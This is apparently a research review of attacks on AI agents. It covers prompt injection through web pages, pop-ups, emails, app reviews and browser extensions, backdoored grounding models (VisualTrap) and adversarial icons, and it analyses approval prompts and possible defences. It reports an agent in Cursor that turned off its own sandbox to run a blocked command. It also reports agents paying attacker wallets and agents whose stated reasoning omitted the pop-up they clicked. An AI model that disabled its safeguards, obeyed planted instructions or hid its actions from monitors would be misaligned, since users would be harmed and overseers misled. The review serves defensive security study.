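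In a later case, approval prompts were useless because the attacker could answer them through the user's browser. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. On November 4, 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code through Claude Desktop, even on another computer signed in to the same account. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) explains that the extension could also approve the prompts. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman warns that other Claude features also let the web direct an agent on the user's machine.

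### One keypress in Cursor

Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, also led a study of the web browsers built into five AI coding products. Ordinary browsers treat every page as potentially hostile, but the vendors had relaxed some of these protections so that their agents could preview projects and read pages. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* gives the results.

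| Product | What a page or file could do | What the user had to do | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command on the computer | Press Enter once | Patched October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Trust the address and sign in | Fixed October 13 |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the disk | Click one link | No longer open |
| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the disk | Click one link | Not fixed |
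| Codex | Read files anywhere on the disk | Click one link | Not fixed |

Only the Cursor attack made the agent run an attacker's command. A web page showed the developer a harmless button labelled "Start setup", with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with one keypress. A developer who had just seen the button would probably expect a setup command and have little reason to refuse.

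Cursor also had a sandbox, which blocked the command at first. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. An agent can do this when it treats a blocked command as a technical problem to solve. The test command only opened the calculator, but a real attacker could have started any program with the developer's privileges. The attack depended on the model and didn't work every time. Forever reported the flaw on September 10, and Cursor fixed it three weeks later without replying.

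In the three products that let a file read the whole disk, the attack began with a project disguised as a financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set up the project, and the assistant offered a link to a file in it. A single click on the link let the file collect private keys and access tokens and send them out.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports about these files because developers must first confirm that they trust a project folder, but Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. The vendors' argument has some merit, since running code from a stranger's project has always been risky. But developers answer the trust prompt before anything suspicious happens, and they may not expect that opening one page will expose files outside the project.

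### Injections on the open web

Researchers staged all these attacks on products. Other evidence shows that the attacks people actually place on websites use text, not altered images.

In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched for known prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. It looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each candidate, and had people review the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

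Google gives only the relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Many of the injections were harmless, such as pranks telling an agent to change its tone or attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business. Some tried to steal data or delete files, but Google found little sophistication and thought many were experiments. The search probably missed subtler attacks because it began with well-known phrases. The archive also leaves out most social media.

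The security company Forcepoint published findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Another page was written to direct payments to a donation link. Several websites used the same templates, so Forcepoint suspected that the attackers had shared tools. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

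Zscaler, also a security company, tested how models responded to two malicious sites it had found online. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one imitated the documentation of a Python library. The site contained instructions saying that coding agents had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and listed a cryptocurrency wallet for the payment. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site with 26 models, and four made the payment, including versions of Llama and Gemini.

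That is 15% of the models tested, not an attack success rate. Zscaler's agent acted autonomously in a sandbox, so the result measures what models do when nobody has to approve a purchase.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference, but no model did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site. A product could therefore check a payee or website against an independent source instead of relying on the model to decide whether a page looks genuine.

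Both sites hid their instructions from people by moving the text off the screen or placing it in metadata. An agent that works only from screenshots might not have seen them.

### What an approval prompt can stop

An approval prompt can stop an attack only if it appears before the action, the attacker can't answer it, and the person notices that something is wrong. The last condition may be the hardest to meet.

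People learn to approve prompts because approving is almost always right. Suppose an agent asks 50 times a day, 250 days a year, and one of those 12,500 requests is hostile. Someone who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99.992% of the time. Before the hostile request arrives, refusing would only have delayed their work, so their experience doesn't prepare them for it.

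ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks as Hackers Could Abuse AI* relays a similar warning from Zenity Labs that users may get used to granting permissions without looking at the details. Refusing some prompts isn't practical. Weizman told Help Net Security that an AI coding tool is unusable until the developer trusts the project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He concludes that the prompt gives no protection. That is probably a little too strong, since some people will refuse to trust a folder from an unknown source, but the prompt can't separate good projects from bad ones when nearly everyone has to accept it.

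The choices in an approval prompt can make this worse. When Gemini CLI asks about a tool, the user can allow the call once, always allow that tool, always allow every tool from that server, or cancel. Someone tired of prompts will be tempted to allow every tool from the server, which would leave them in much the same position as the people whose Zapier setup had approved everything in advance.

Products can reduce this habit by asking less often, since users are more likely to read five prompts a day than fifty. An agent searching a shop for glasses doesn't need approval for each search, but it should ask before it spends money, sends data to someone new, runs an unfamiliar command or turns off a safeguard. The risk is that an attacker may find a way to do harm through an action that the developer considered too minor to need approval.

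The confirmation prompt also has to contain enough information to expose the attack. Suppose a hostile listing has changed the delivery address for the glasses. A box with only the text "Allow `place_order`?" would look the same for an honest order. A useful prompt would show the item, price, seller and full address, and would show that the address came from a listing and not from the user. To show the source of the address, the product must record where each value came from.

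Software should build this display from the actual call instead of asking the model for a summary, since the attacker may be influencing the model. It should also show every value that matters, unlike the Cursor dialog in Invariant Labs' test, which left out the private key. For Claude for Chrome, the missing information was who had started the task, which matters because a request to read Gmail is normal if the user clicked the button but alarming if an unrelated extension did.

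Even a clear approval prompt might not stop the $3 payment in Zscaler's test. A developer could see the correct amount and wallet address and still approve it, because software licences do cost money and the error seems real. The prompt would help more if it also said that the demand came from a page the agent had found by searching and that the user had never mentioned a purchase, though some people would still pay.

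The approval prompt has to appear somewhere that web pages and other extensions can't alter, and it must reject clicks made by scripts. Each approval should cover one action with the values shown. Changing the recipient, or repeating a blocked command with the sandbox off, is a new action and needs a new approval.

None of this helps when an agent runs unattended, as in an automated workflow or in "Act without asking" mode, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. The developer has to decide in advance which actions the software will refuse.

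## Readable instructions on web pages, emails and app screens

An attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction if nobody is watching the screen. A person would probably close a pop-up asking for their bank documents, but people use agents so that they don't have to watch. Since 2024, researchers have tested how agents respond to visible hostile text in pop-ups, emails, chat messages and app reviews. These attacks don't require the model's weights, unlike attacks that alter an image to make a model write an exact command.

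### Pop-ups that agents clicked in 2024

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to two test environments, one with desktop tasks and one with websites. The agents ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where it appeared.

The test environment ignored these clicks, so each one only wasted a step, but an agent could click the pop-up repeatedly. The wasted steps were enough to keep every agent from completing more than 10% of the desktop tasks, although the best agent had completed 58% without pop-ups. Agents clicked blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps, so they were responding to the words.

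By default, each pop-up showed a short summary of the user's request, which made it look like the next step of the task. A real attacker would rarely know that request, so Zhang and colleagues also tried pop-ups with either a fake virus alert or a language model's guess at the request, based on the contents of the screen. The table shows how often the agents clicked each kind.

| Text on the pop-up | Desktop tasks, screenshot only | Desktop tasks, screenshot and text | Websites, screenshot and text |
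|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Fake virus alert | 90% | 58% | 1% |
| A guess at the request | 54% | 34% | 8% |

The agents in the last two columns also received a text description of the elements on the screen. They were much better at ignoring the virus alert, possibly because their safety training had covered such warnings in text. Guessing the user's request worked less well than using the real one in every case, so the 86% applies to an attacker who knows what the user asked for.

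The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. In some successful attacks, the agent's reasoning described a sensible next step and never mentioned the pop-up, but the agent still clicked on it. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

### VPI-Bench and its four parts

Attacks in the pop-up study ended when the agent clicked. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent would go on to leak a file or delete something. Its threat model assumes that the attacker knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works, and leaves instructions in places agents are likely to visit.

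- The user makes a harmless request, such as buying glasses at the cheapest price.
- The agent carries out the request on an imitation of a well-known website.
- The page displays the attacker's instruction. It might tell the agent to find a document with bank details on the computer and use it to fill in a form.
- The test environment contains whatever the instruction needs, in this case a file with made-up bank details. Without the file, the attack would fail even if the agent obeyed.

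Cao and colleagues built 306 cases on five imitation sites.

| Site | User's request | Where the instruction appears | Computer-use cases | Browser-use cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Buy the cheapest glasses | Pop-up | 60 | 19 |
| Booking | Book the cheapest hotel in New York | Pop-up | 60 | 19 |
| BBC | Summarise today's news | Pop-up | 60 | 19 |
| Messenger | Reply to messages | Chat message | 13 | 10 |
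| Email | Reply to emails, or summarise them | Email | 26 | 20 |

In the computer-use cases, the attacker wanted the agent to upload, change or delete local files, or run commands. A browser-use agent has no access to local files, so the browser-use cases involved Google Drive documents, or sending and deleting messages.

Messenger and email are the most realistic of the five, because anyone can send a stranger a message. Cao and colleagues argue that a seller could place the Amazon instruction on their own shop page, but a seller can't normally open a pop-up form over the real Amazon site. To do that, an attacker would more likely need a malicious advertisement or a flaw in the site. The three sites with pop-ups make up 77% of the cases.

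The attack is also only partly visual for browser-use agents, because they use both the page's code and the screen, and the instruction appears in both. Their results therefore don't show whether they would have obeyed the instruction if they had only seen it on the screen.

### Attempted and completed attacks

Cao and colleagues report the rates of attempted and completed attacks. An attack counts as attempted if the agent takes any action towards the attacker's goal, and as completed only if it carries out every step. If the instruction is to upload a file and then delete it, an agent that only uploads the file has not completed the attack, even though the file has leaked. The completed rate therefore understates the harm, while the attempted rate overstates it by including agents that opened a folder and got no further.

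Three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the attack and whether it had completed it. Each model received the user's request, the attacker's goal and a log of the agent's actions. To test this method, the researchers labelled 100 logs by hand. The majority vote matched their labels for attempts on 98 logs and for completion on 95.

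GPT-4o alone scored 97 and 95, so the other two jurors added very little. With only 100 logs, the jury's true accuracy on completed attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. That is good enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from 90%, but not 37% from 42%. The people and the jury also worked from the same logs, so if a log wrongly recorded a successful upload, both could have made the same mistake.

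### Results for the two types of agent

Cao and colleagues ran every case three times. The table gives the attempted rate, then the completed rate. Newer models have superseded all those tested, so the results are mainly useful for comparing conditions within the study.

| Agent's model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer use** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% / 32% | 59% / 37% | 19% / 17% | 59% / 46% | 39% / 37% |
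| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% / 4% | 18% / 12% | 1% / 0% | 54% / 51% | 46% / 45% |
| **Browser use** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 97% | 23% / 17% | 42% / 37% |
| GPT-5 | 100% / 97% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 77% | 57% / 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 88% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 49% | 67% / 60% | 45% / 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 97% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 84% | 87% / 73% | 57% / 47% |
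| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% / 74% | 98% / 86% | 100% / 88% | 63% / 53% | 50% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% / 79% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 83% | 80% / 70% | 57% / 42% |

The highest attack completion rate for computer-use agents was 51%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Messenger (20 of 39 runs). For browser-use agents, it was 100%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Amazon (all 57 runs).

The two computer-use agents behaved differently on the sites with pop-ups. On Booking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the attack and declined to act in 64% of runs, compared with 17% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both recognised attacks by email less than 16% of the time.

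Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate screens. It attempted 79% of the attacks on Amazon and 70% on Messenger but completed none. As in the later tests with altered images, it lacked the skill to carry out the attacker's instructions. In one run, it wrote that it should check its notes for the bank account number a message had asked for, but it never opened them.

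### Whether built-in defences explain the gap

Computer-use agents did much better than browser-use agents on the sites with pop-ups. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's training against injection and the extra layer of protection in its computer-use framework. The browser-use framework had no such layer.

The results don't establish this, because the two types of agent ran in different frameworks and on different test cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most useful comparison because it is the only model tested in both frameworks. Its training was the same in each, so training can't explain the difference between its two sets of results.

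The extra layer might explain Claude's results on Amazon, where it completed 32% of attacks as a computer-use agent and 100% as a browser-use agent. But on Messenger the computer-use rate was higher, at 46% compared with 17% for browser use, and on email both rates were 37%. If the layer explains the Amazon gap, it must have worked on pop-ups and failed on messages. That is possible, since a pop-up that asks for a bank document looks more suspicious than a message from a contact, but nobody tested it.

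Computer-use agents may also have completed a smaller share of attacks because finding a local file, uploading it and then deleting it takes several steps in different programs, while the browser-use cases stayed within the browser. This explains less of the difference in attempts, because a single step toward the attacker's goal counted as an attempt. The browser-use agents could also read the instruction in the page's code, which may have made it harder to overlook.

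To measure the effect of the defences, researchers would have to run one model on the same cases in the same framework, with and without the extra layer. Only Anthropic could have done this, because the layer was proprietary.

### Replies and summaries

In half of the email cases, the user asked for replies to emails, and in the other half for a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running as a browser-use agent, attempted 96.67% of the attacks when the user wanted replies and 16.67% when the user wanted a summary.

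These percentages come from ten cases for each request, each run three times, so Gemini attempted the attack in 29 of 30 runs for one request and 5 of 30 for the other. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be chance. Cao and colleagues conclude that an agent is more likely to adopt a hostile instruction that resembles the user's task. Nine of the ten attacks involved sending an email, which an agent writing replies was about to do anyway.

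The request for replies also leaves it unclear what the user has authorised, whereas a request for a summary gives the agent no reason to send anything. If the user has said "reply to my emails" and an email asks for a document, sending the document is one way to do what the user asked. A human assistant would know that some documents are private, or would check first.

The similarity between the injected instruction and the user's task doesn't fully explain the results on the BBC site. The user wanted only a summary of the news, and the pop-up contained an unrelated instruction, such as to fill in a form with private data. The computer-use agents mostly ignored it, which fits the theory, but the six browser-use agents attempted the attack in 95% to 100% of runs.

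The form of the attack may matter as much as its subject. A pop-up covers the page, so an agent may treat it as an obstacle it has to deal with before reading the news. An agent summarising an inbox can describe a hostile email and move on. Testing the same instruction in a pop-up and in the text of an article would show how much the form matters.

The 2024 pop-up results fit better with the idea that an instruction's relatedness to the user's request matters, since agents clicked most often on pop-ups that repeated the request. An attacker can exploit this without knowing the request. People often ask agents to answer messages, so a message containing an instruction to reply will match many users' requests.

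### Early and late placement

On Messenger and email, Cao and colleagues also varied when the computer-use agents encountered the attack. In early placement, the hostile message appeared in the agent's first screenshot, for instance at the top of the inbox. In late placement, it appeared in a later screenshot, after the agent had dealt with other messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late attacks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones, but both were vulnerable to each. This difference could be due to chance, since there were so few cases on these two sites. An agent that has started its task properly can still be misled by a hostile message it reaches later, so a check at the beginning of the task would not be enough.

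### Warnings in the system prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the agent about the attack in its system prompt. Zhang and colleagues added a warning to ignore pop-ups, but it barely changed how often agents clicked them. Click rates went from 93% to 96% for the screenshot-only agent, from 92% to 93% for the desktop agent that also received text, and from 62% to 60% on websites.

A second warning also told the agents to ignore instructions on the screen about where to click. It lowered the rates to 52%, 72% and 60%, but an agent that obeyed it might also ignore legitimate instructions on a page. Repeating the warning at every step helped the screenshot-only agent more, but that agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks, and in 44% after a small change to the pop-up's wording.

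Cao and colleagues used a more careful warning, in which they explained prompt injection and told the agent not to obey anything on the screen that didn't match the user's intent. They tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both frameworks, and with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as browser-use agents. Attack rates fell for some combinations of model and site and rose for others, with no clear effect overall.

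Like the warnings against the forced-call jailbreak, this warning depends on the model recognising the attack. An agent that mistakes a request in an email for part of its task will not apply the warning to it.

A system prompt may matter little once a model has learned to resist injections. In a later test, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) placed handwritten text injections on web pages and tried four system prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions on the page. No attack succeeded with any prompt in 24 runs per model, so the resistance must have come mainly from training. Since every attack failed even with the other prompts, the test can't show whether the strictest one helped.

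### The same pages with newer models

Saban also reran 50 cases on the VPI-Bench pages, half with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and half with GPT-5.4. On the three sites with pop-ups, the agents attempted 1 of 30 attacks. On Messenger and email, they attempted 5 of 20.

In all six of these cases, the agent went to an outside site that the attack called for, such as Google Drive, but couldn't finish because it couldn't log in. Saban points out that an attacker could send agents to a fake site without this obstacle.

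The browser-use agents in the original study attempted nearly all of the pop-up attacks, and the improvement since then is too large to be luck, even though attempts were counted differently. It isn't clear that the newer models are any better on messages and emails. With 20 cases, a measured rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%, a range that includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates on email.

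The older Claude models' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the site and the framework. Saban gives the range as 51% to 100%, which exaggerates the contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 now have successors too.

### Comments and reviews in mobile apps

Pop-ups are easy to notice, and an attacker may be unable to place one. Guo, Liu and colleagues studied text that any user of a mobile app can post, such as a comment, a product review or a profile, in *MIRAGE* (May 2026). In their example, a user wants to read reviews about a phone's battery life, and a planted review gets the agent to tap "Add to Cart" instead.

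The automated attack has three stages. First, a model finds the parts of a screenshot where ordinary users can write. The second stage writes text that suits the location and the attacker's aim, and an image editor draws it in the app's style. The last stage discards poor results and balances the collection. This process produced 1,111 altered screenshots from 96 originals, which came from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok.

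Five models each received a screenshot and a harmless request, and chose one action. An attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action. Success rates ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o mini.

The attacker's aim affected the success rate more than the model did. Text that asked the agent to wait succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4o mini, probably because apps often ask people to wait. Attempts to make agents tap something else, follow an account or grant a permission succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. The average success rate therefore combines a brief delay with much more serious actions.

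The overall rates are hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues didn't test the models on the same screens without the hostile text. They also made the users' requests vague so that at least three places on the screen, including the one with the hostile text, would be reasonable to tap. An agent might have tapped that place anyway, and the tap would still count as a successful attack. This matters less for actions such as waiting, which the user's request wouldn't normally call for.

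### Realistic text was not more effective

Guo and colleagues found almost no relationship between how realistic a fake screenshot looked and how many agents it fooled. They had a language model rate the realism of 200 altered screenshots. The correlation between its ratings and the number of agents fooled was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that a filter that looks for badly made fakes would not catch the most effective attacks.

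The conclusion may be right, but this correlation would be close to zero even if realism mattered. The last stage had already removed the worst fakes, so there was little variation left to compare. The ratings were also unreliable, and random errors in them would hide any relationship. The model's ratings agreed only weakly with people's, and three human raters hardly agreed with one another.

A comparison with an earlier attack, AgentHazard, is more convincing. People rated AgentHazard's screenshots as less realistic (2.52 out of 5, compared with 3.02), but its success rate was 5 to 21 percentage points higher on the three apps that both collections covered. A fake screen evidently doesn't have to look realistic to people to fool an agent. When Guo and colleagues asked a small model to identify altered screens, it flagged 59% of the attacks but also 36% of the genuine screens.

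The wording seems to matter more. When the researchers replaced the tailored text with a fixed template for each aim, the success rate fell from 33% to 21% on GPT-4o mini and from 24% to 10% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The two versions used different sets of screenshots, and the template text looked less realistic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. But the drop is consistent with the results for pop-ups and emails, where instructions worked best when they fitted the task.

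### The other MIRAGE

A month later, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) published an unrelated attack on web agents, also called *MIRAGE*. The attacker controls a small area of a trusted page, such as an advertising slot, and fills it with an optimised image that contains no readable instruction. The researchers made the images with full access to the open models they tested, so the results provide little evidence about closed models.

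Dai and colleagues also placed a readable instruction in the same small area, but it worked far less often than the optimised image. An attacker with the model's weights therefore has good reason to prefer an optimised image, while readable text remains easier for attackers without them.

### Limiting what the agent can do for each request

Cao and colleagues suggest using a separate guard model that compares each action with the user's request, and an operating system that restricts an agent more tightly than it restricts a person. They tested neither idea. Their results suggest a simpler measure, giving the agent only the abilities it needs for the request.

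An agent that summarises emails does not need to send or delete any. Without those abilities, it could not have completed any of the ten browser-use attacks in the summary cases, whether or not the model detected them. Removing an ability is easy with function calls, because the developer can leave out the function that sends email. It is harder when the agent works on the screen, because the Send button is still there.

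Replies are harder to protect because the agent must be able to send something. One limit would let the agent answer from the conversation but require the user's approval before it attaches a file or copies in anything from elsewhere. The user would then have to approve some legitimate replies too, such as one that sends a colleague the report they asked for. Allowing the agent to write only to people who have already written to the user would not help, because the attacker is one of them.

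## Attacks on the step that decides where to click

A planted instruction changes what an agent decides to do. An attacker can also interfere with visual grounding, the step that turns a description such as "the Cancel button" into a position on the screen, without changing the agent's plan.

### From a plan to a pair of coordinates

Developers build grounding into an agent in one of two ways, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *VisualTrap*.

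In a single-model agent, one model writes both the action type, such as a click, and the coordinates. It may also describe what it is going to click, but nothing guarantees that the description and the coordinates refer to the same button.

A modular agent has a planner and a separate grounding model. The planner receives the screenshot, the user's task and a history of earlier actions, and writes the action type and a short description of the target, such as "the Cancel button below the total". The grounding model receives only that description and the screenshot, and returns coordinates. Without the user's request, it can't detect that a click would spend money against the user's wishes. The planner's only evidence of where the click landed is the next screenshot.

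Suppose the glasses cost more than the user allowed. The agent plans to click "Cancel", but the coordinates land on "Pay". A monitor that checks only the plan won't flag this, since cancelling is the right decision. The mistake is visible in the next screenshot, after the agent has paid.

In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) treat this mismatch as a security problem with three causes: the model may misjudge the position, compromised software may alter the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen may change before the click. To show how little tampering is needed, they swapped the pictures of two buttons in a screenshot of a security dashboard. Clicking on the apparent "Acknowledge Alert" button then opened the dialog for resetting an administrator's credentials. No model took part in this demonstration, but a model given the altered screenshot could not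 have known that the buttons had been swapped.

Ordinary mistakes can hide an attack. The two main models in *VisualTrap*, both small and old, found the right element only 71% and 79% of the time before anyone tampered with them, so a few strange clicks would not have stood out.

### A backdoor in the grounding model

VisualTrap plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger is present. Grounding models learn from large collections of examples, each with a screenshot, a description of an element and its correct coordinates. Ye and colleagues added a small patch of noise to some of the screenshots and replaced the correct coordinates with the position of the patch, leaving the descriptions unchanged. The trained model found elements normally on ordinary screens, but chose the patch whenever one was present, whatever element was described.

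An attacker could later put the patch in a product photo, a profile picture or a video thumbnail. In one example, an agent searching eBay for a MacBook initially ignored the cookie notice. When the researchers put the patch on the notice's "Accept All" button, the agent clicked the button instead.

The researchers normally poisoned 10% of the grounding examples, or 6,551 of about 65,500. The table shows how often the resulting models clicked on the patch.

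| Setting | Test | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding model by itself | Phone, desktop and web screens | 94% | 95% |
| Single-model agent, after clean fine-tuning | Phone tasks | 73–75% | 86–91% |
| Single-model agent, after clean fine-tuning | Web tasks | 91–94% | 97–98% |
| GPT-4o as planner, poisoned grounding model | Web tasks | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-4o as planner, poisoned grounding model | Desktop tasks | 39% | 42% |

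Models without the backdoor clicked there at most 9% of the time. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the attack on the grounding model still succeeded almost 90% of the time when the poisoned training targeted the part that processes images.

The backdoor barely affected normal performance. Average grounding accuracy went from 71.0% to 71.6% for the smaller model and from 79.0% to 78.7% for the larger one. In the single-model agents, the share of correct steps changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. A developer who tested such an agent on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

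The modular results matter most for monitoring because the attack required neither tampering with GPT-4o nor changing its plans. The lower rates on desktop tasks probably don't mean that desktops are safer, because in a different test the grounding models alone chose the patch on 97% to 98% of desktop screens. Ye and colleagues suggest that the rates were lower because the desktop tasks had much larger screenshots, which the model shrinks before processing, distorting the patch.

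"Clean fine-tuning" means training the poisoned model further on harmless task data, as a developer would when turning it into an agent. Ye and colleagues used LoRA for this, which saves compute by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They didn't test full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and acknowledge that it might erase the backdoor.

The backdoor survived fine-tuning better in the vision part of the smaller model than in the language part. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 9% to 53% when the poisoned training had changed only the language part, and 74% to 92% when it had changed only the vision part. The researchers also tested extra training on clean grounding examples as a defence, and it too worked better against a backdoor in the language part. Using an amount equal to 30% of the original training data cut the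 success rate from 80% to 40% for a backdoor in the language part, but even 50% had little effect on one in the vision part.

An attacker could plant the backdoor by slipping examples into a public dataset, working inside the company that trains the model, or publishing a poisoned model for others to download. Poisoning 5% of a dataset may be harder than it sounds. The experiments used a tenth of a larger collection, so if the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number, an attacker would need to get about 33,000 of them into the full version. Someone who publishes a model avoids this problem because they control all of its training.

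### Harmless icons that attract clicks

Attackers can also misdirect grounding without tampering with the model. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added ordinary icons from real interfaces to screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. The icons contained nothing harmful for a safety filter to flag.

The attack searches for icons that work on a particular screen.

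1. A language model receives the screenshot, the instruction for the next click and the position of the correct element. It suggests which icons to add and where.
2. Software finds the closest matches in a large collection of real icons and pastes them in. It rejects icons that cover too much of the correct element or look too much like it.
3. The target model chooses where to click. If it still clicks correctly, the search continues from the most promising version of the screen.

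The search could try up to 15 versions of each screen. Yang and colleagues started with 885 screens on which two specialist models had clicked correctly. They scored every other model only on the screens where it had clicked correctly without added icons.

They defined two levels of success. An attack reaches level 1 if the model clicks anywhere other than the correct element, and level 2 if it clicks one of the added icons. The table gives results for three of the models. Ranges cover two sets of icons, one made by testing against UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the other by testing against GUI-Owl-7B.

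| Model | Random icons, level 1 | Chosen icons, level 1 | Chosen icons, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 22% | 15–16% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8% | 33–34% | 23–24% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23% | 51–52% | 23–28% |

Chosen icons caused more misses than random ones on all 19 models tested, which came from eight families. On the most robust models, they caused 3.5 to 6.9 times as many. The ratio was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which missed least often.

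These ratios probably overstate the benefit of choosing icons carefully. The random-icon results stop after 15 icons in total, which could mean as few as five versions of a screen, while the search could use 15 versions. Two other search methods with the same number of tries as the new one give a fairer comparison. They made UI-TARS miss on 18% to 19% of screens and GUI-Owl on 37% to 39%. The new method still clearly beats both, but by a factor of less than two.

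All these rates are also based on the best of many tries. The first altered screen made UI-TARS miss about 6% of the time and GUI-Owl about 11%. An attacker who can't test icons on a similar model beforehand should expect rates closer to those.

Larger models weren't always safer. Among the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models, the miss rate fell from about 38% for the smallest to 25% for the largest. But OpenCUA-32B, a model built for operating computers, missed on 56% to 59% of screens, compared with 52% for its 7B version. Training a model heavily on interfaces may teach it to rely on the shapes and positions of icons, which this attack imitates.

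### Whether the icons transfer and keep working

Icons made by testing against UI-TARS worked about as well on every model as those made by testing against GUI-Owl. The difference was about one percentage point on most models. Yang and colleagues describe it that way for every model, but the rates for GUI-Owl-1.5-4B were 33% and 37%.

The attacker gained almost nothing from testing on the exact model under attack. UI-TARS even missed slightly more often with the icons made for GUI-Owl. The confusion therefore seems to come from the layout of the screen rather than the quirks of one model. By contrast, the optimised patches that make a model write a whole command usually fail on unrelated models. The models still differed in how vulnerable they were, with miss rates from 22% to 59%. That range excludes Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which got only about 100 of the original screens right and missed most of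 those even with random icons.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the chosen icons attracted clicks or just added clutter. After the first miss on a screen, they ran the remaining tries and counted how often the model clicked an added icon. UI-TARS did so in 20% to 23% of later tries and GUI-Owl in about 16%, compared with less than 1% for random icons. They conclude that the chosen icons are "persistent attractors".

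The test shows that chosen icons attract clicks, but it is weaker evidence that they keep attracting them. The search builds on its best version of a screen, so icons that had worked would normally have stayed in later rounds, along with any new ones. The random method started afresh each time, so a random icon that had attracted a click had no chance to attract another. A better test would show the model the same altered screen repeatedly, with small changes in the wording of the task.

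### Whether a misplaced click causes harm

The clicks in the icon study had no effect because the icons were pasted onto stored screenshots and each test ended with one set of coordinates. A level 1 success may be a click on an empty part of the page, which wastes one of the agent's steps. Level 2 is closer to a real attack because the click lands where the attacker wanted, but it causes harm only if clicking there triggers a harmful action.

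The same applies to most of the *VisualTrap* results, which count clicks on the patch. Accepting cookies is a minor harm, but a misplaced click on "Pay", "Delete" or "Allow" could be serious, and an agent can't always undo it.

The two attacks also suit different attackers. VisualTrap requires access to the training data or the model, and the attacker must then get the patch onto a screen. But the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user's task, because the patch overrides every description. An ordinary product photo might be enough, although the agent would then click the photo, which in a shop usually opens the listing. To cause a payment, the patch would have to be on or very near the payment button.

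The icon attack needs access only to the page, not to the model. However, the search received the instruction for the next click and the position of the correct element, and it could place icons almost anywhere. Someone who runs a website can guess what an agent will click at checkout and put an icon beside it, but a seller on someone else's shop controls only a photo and some text. Yang and colleagues didn't test icons confined to such an area, so their rates may not apply to sellers.

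### Checks on the click target

Defending against these attacks requires checking where the click will land. Four kinds of check seem suitable, but some have been tested much more than others.

| Check before the click | Testing so far |
|---|---|
| Look up the coordinates in the page's own list of elements | Appears as an instruction to a model; not tested as a defence in these studies |
| Identify what is under the pointer | Tested on ordinary mistakes and simulated misclicks |
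| Require two grounding models to agree | Not tested in these studies |
| Check whether the screen has changed | Tested against attacks that change the screen |

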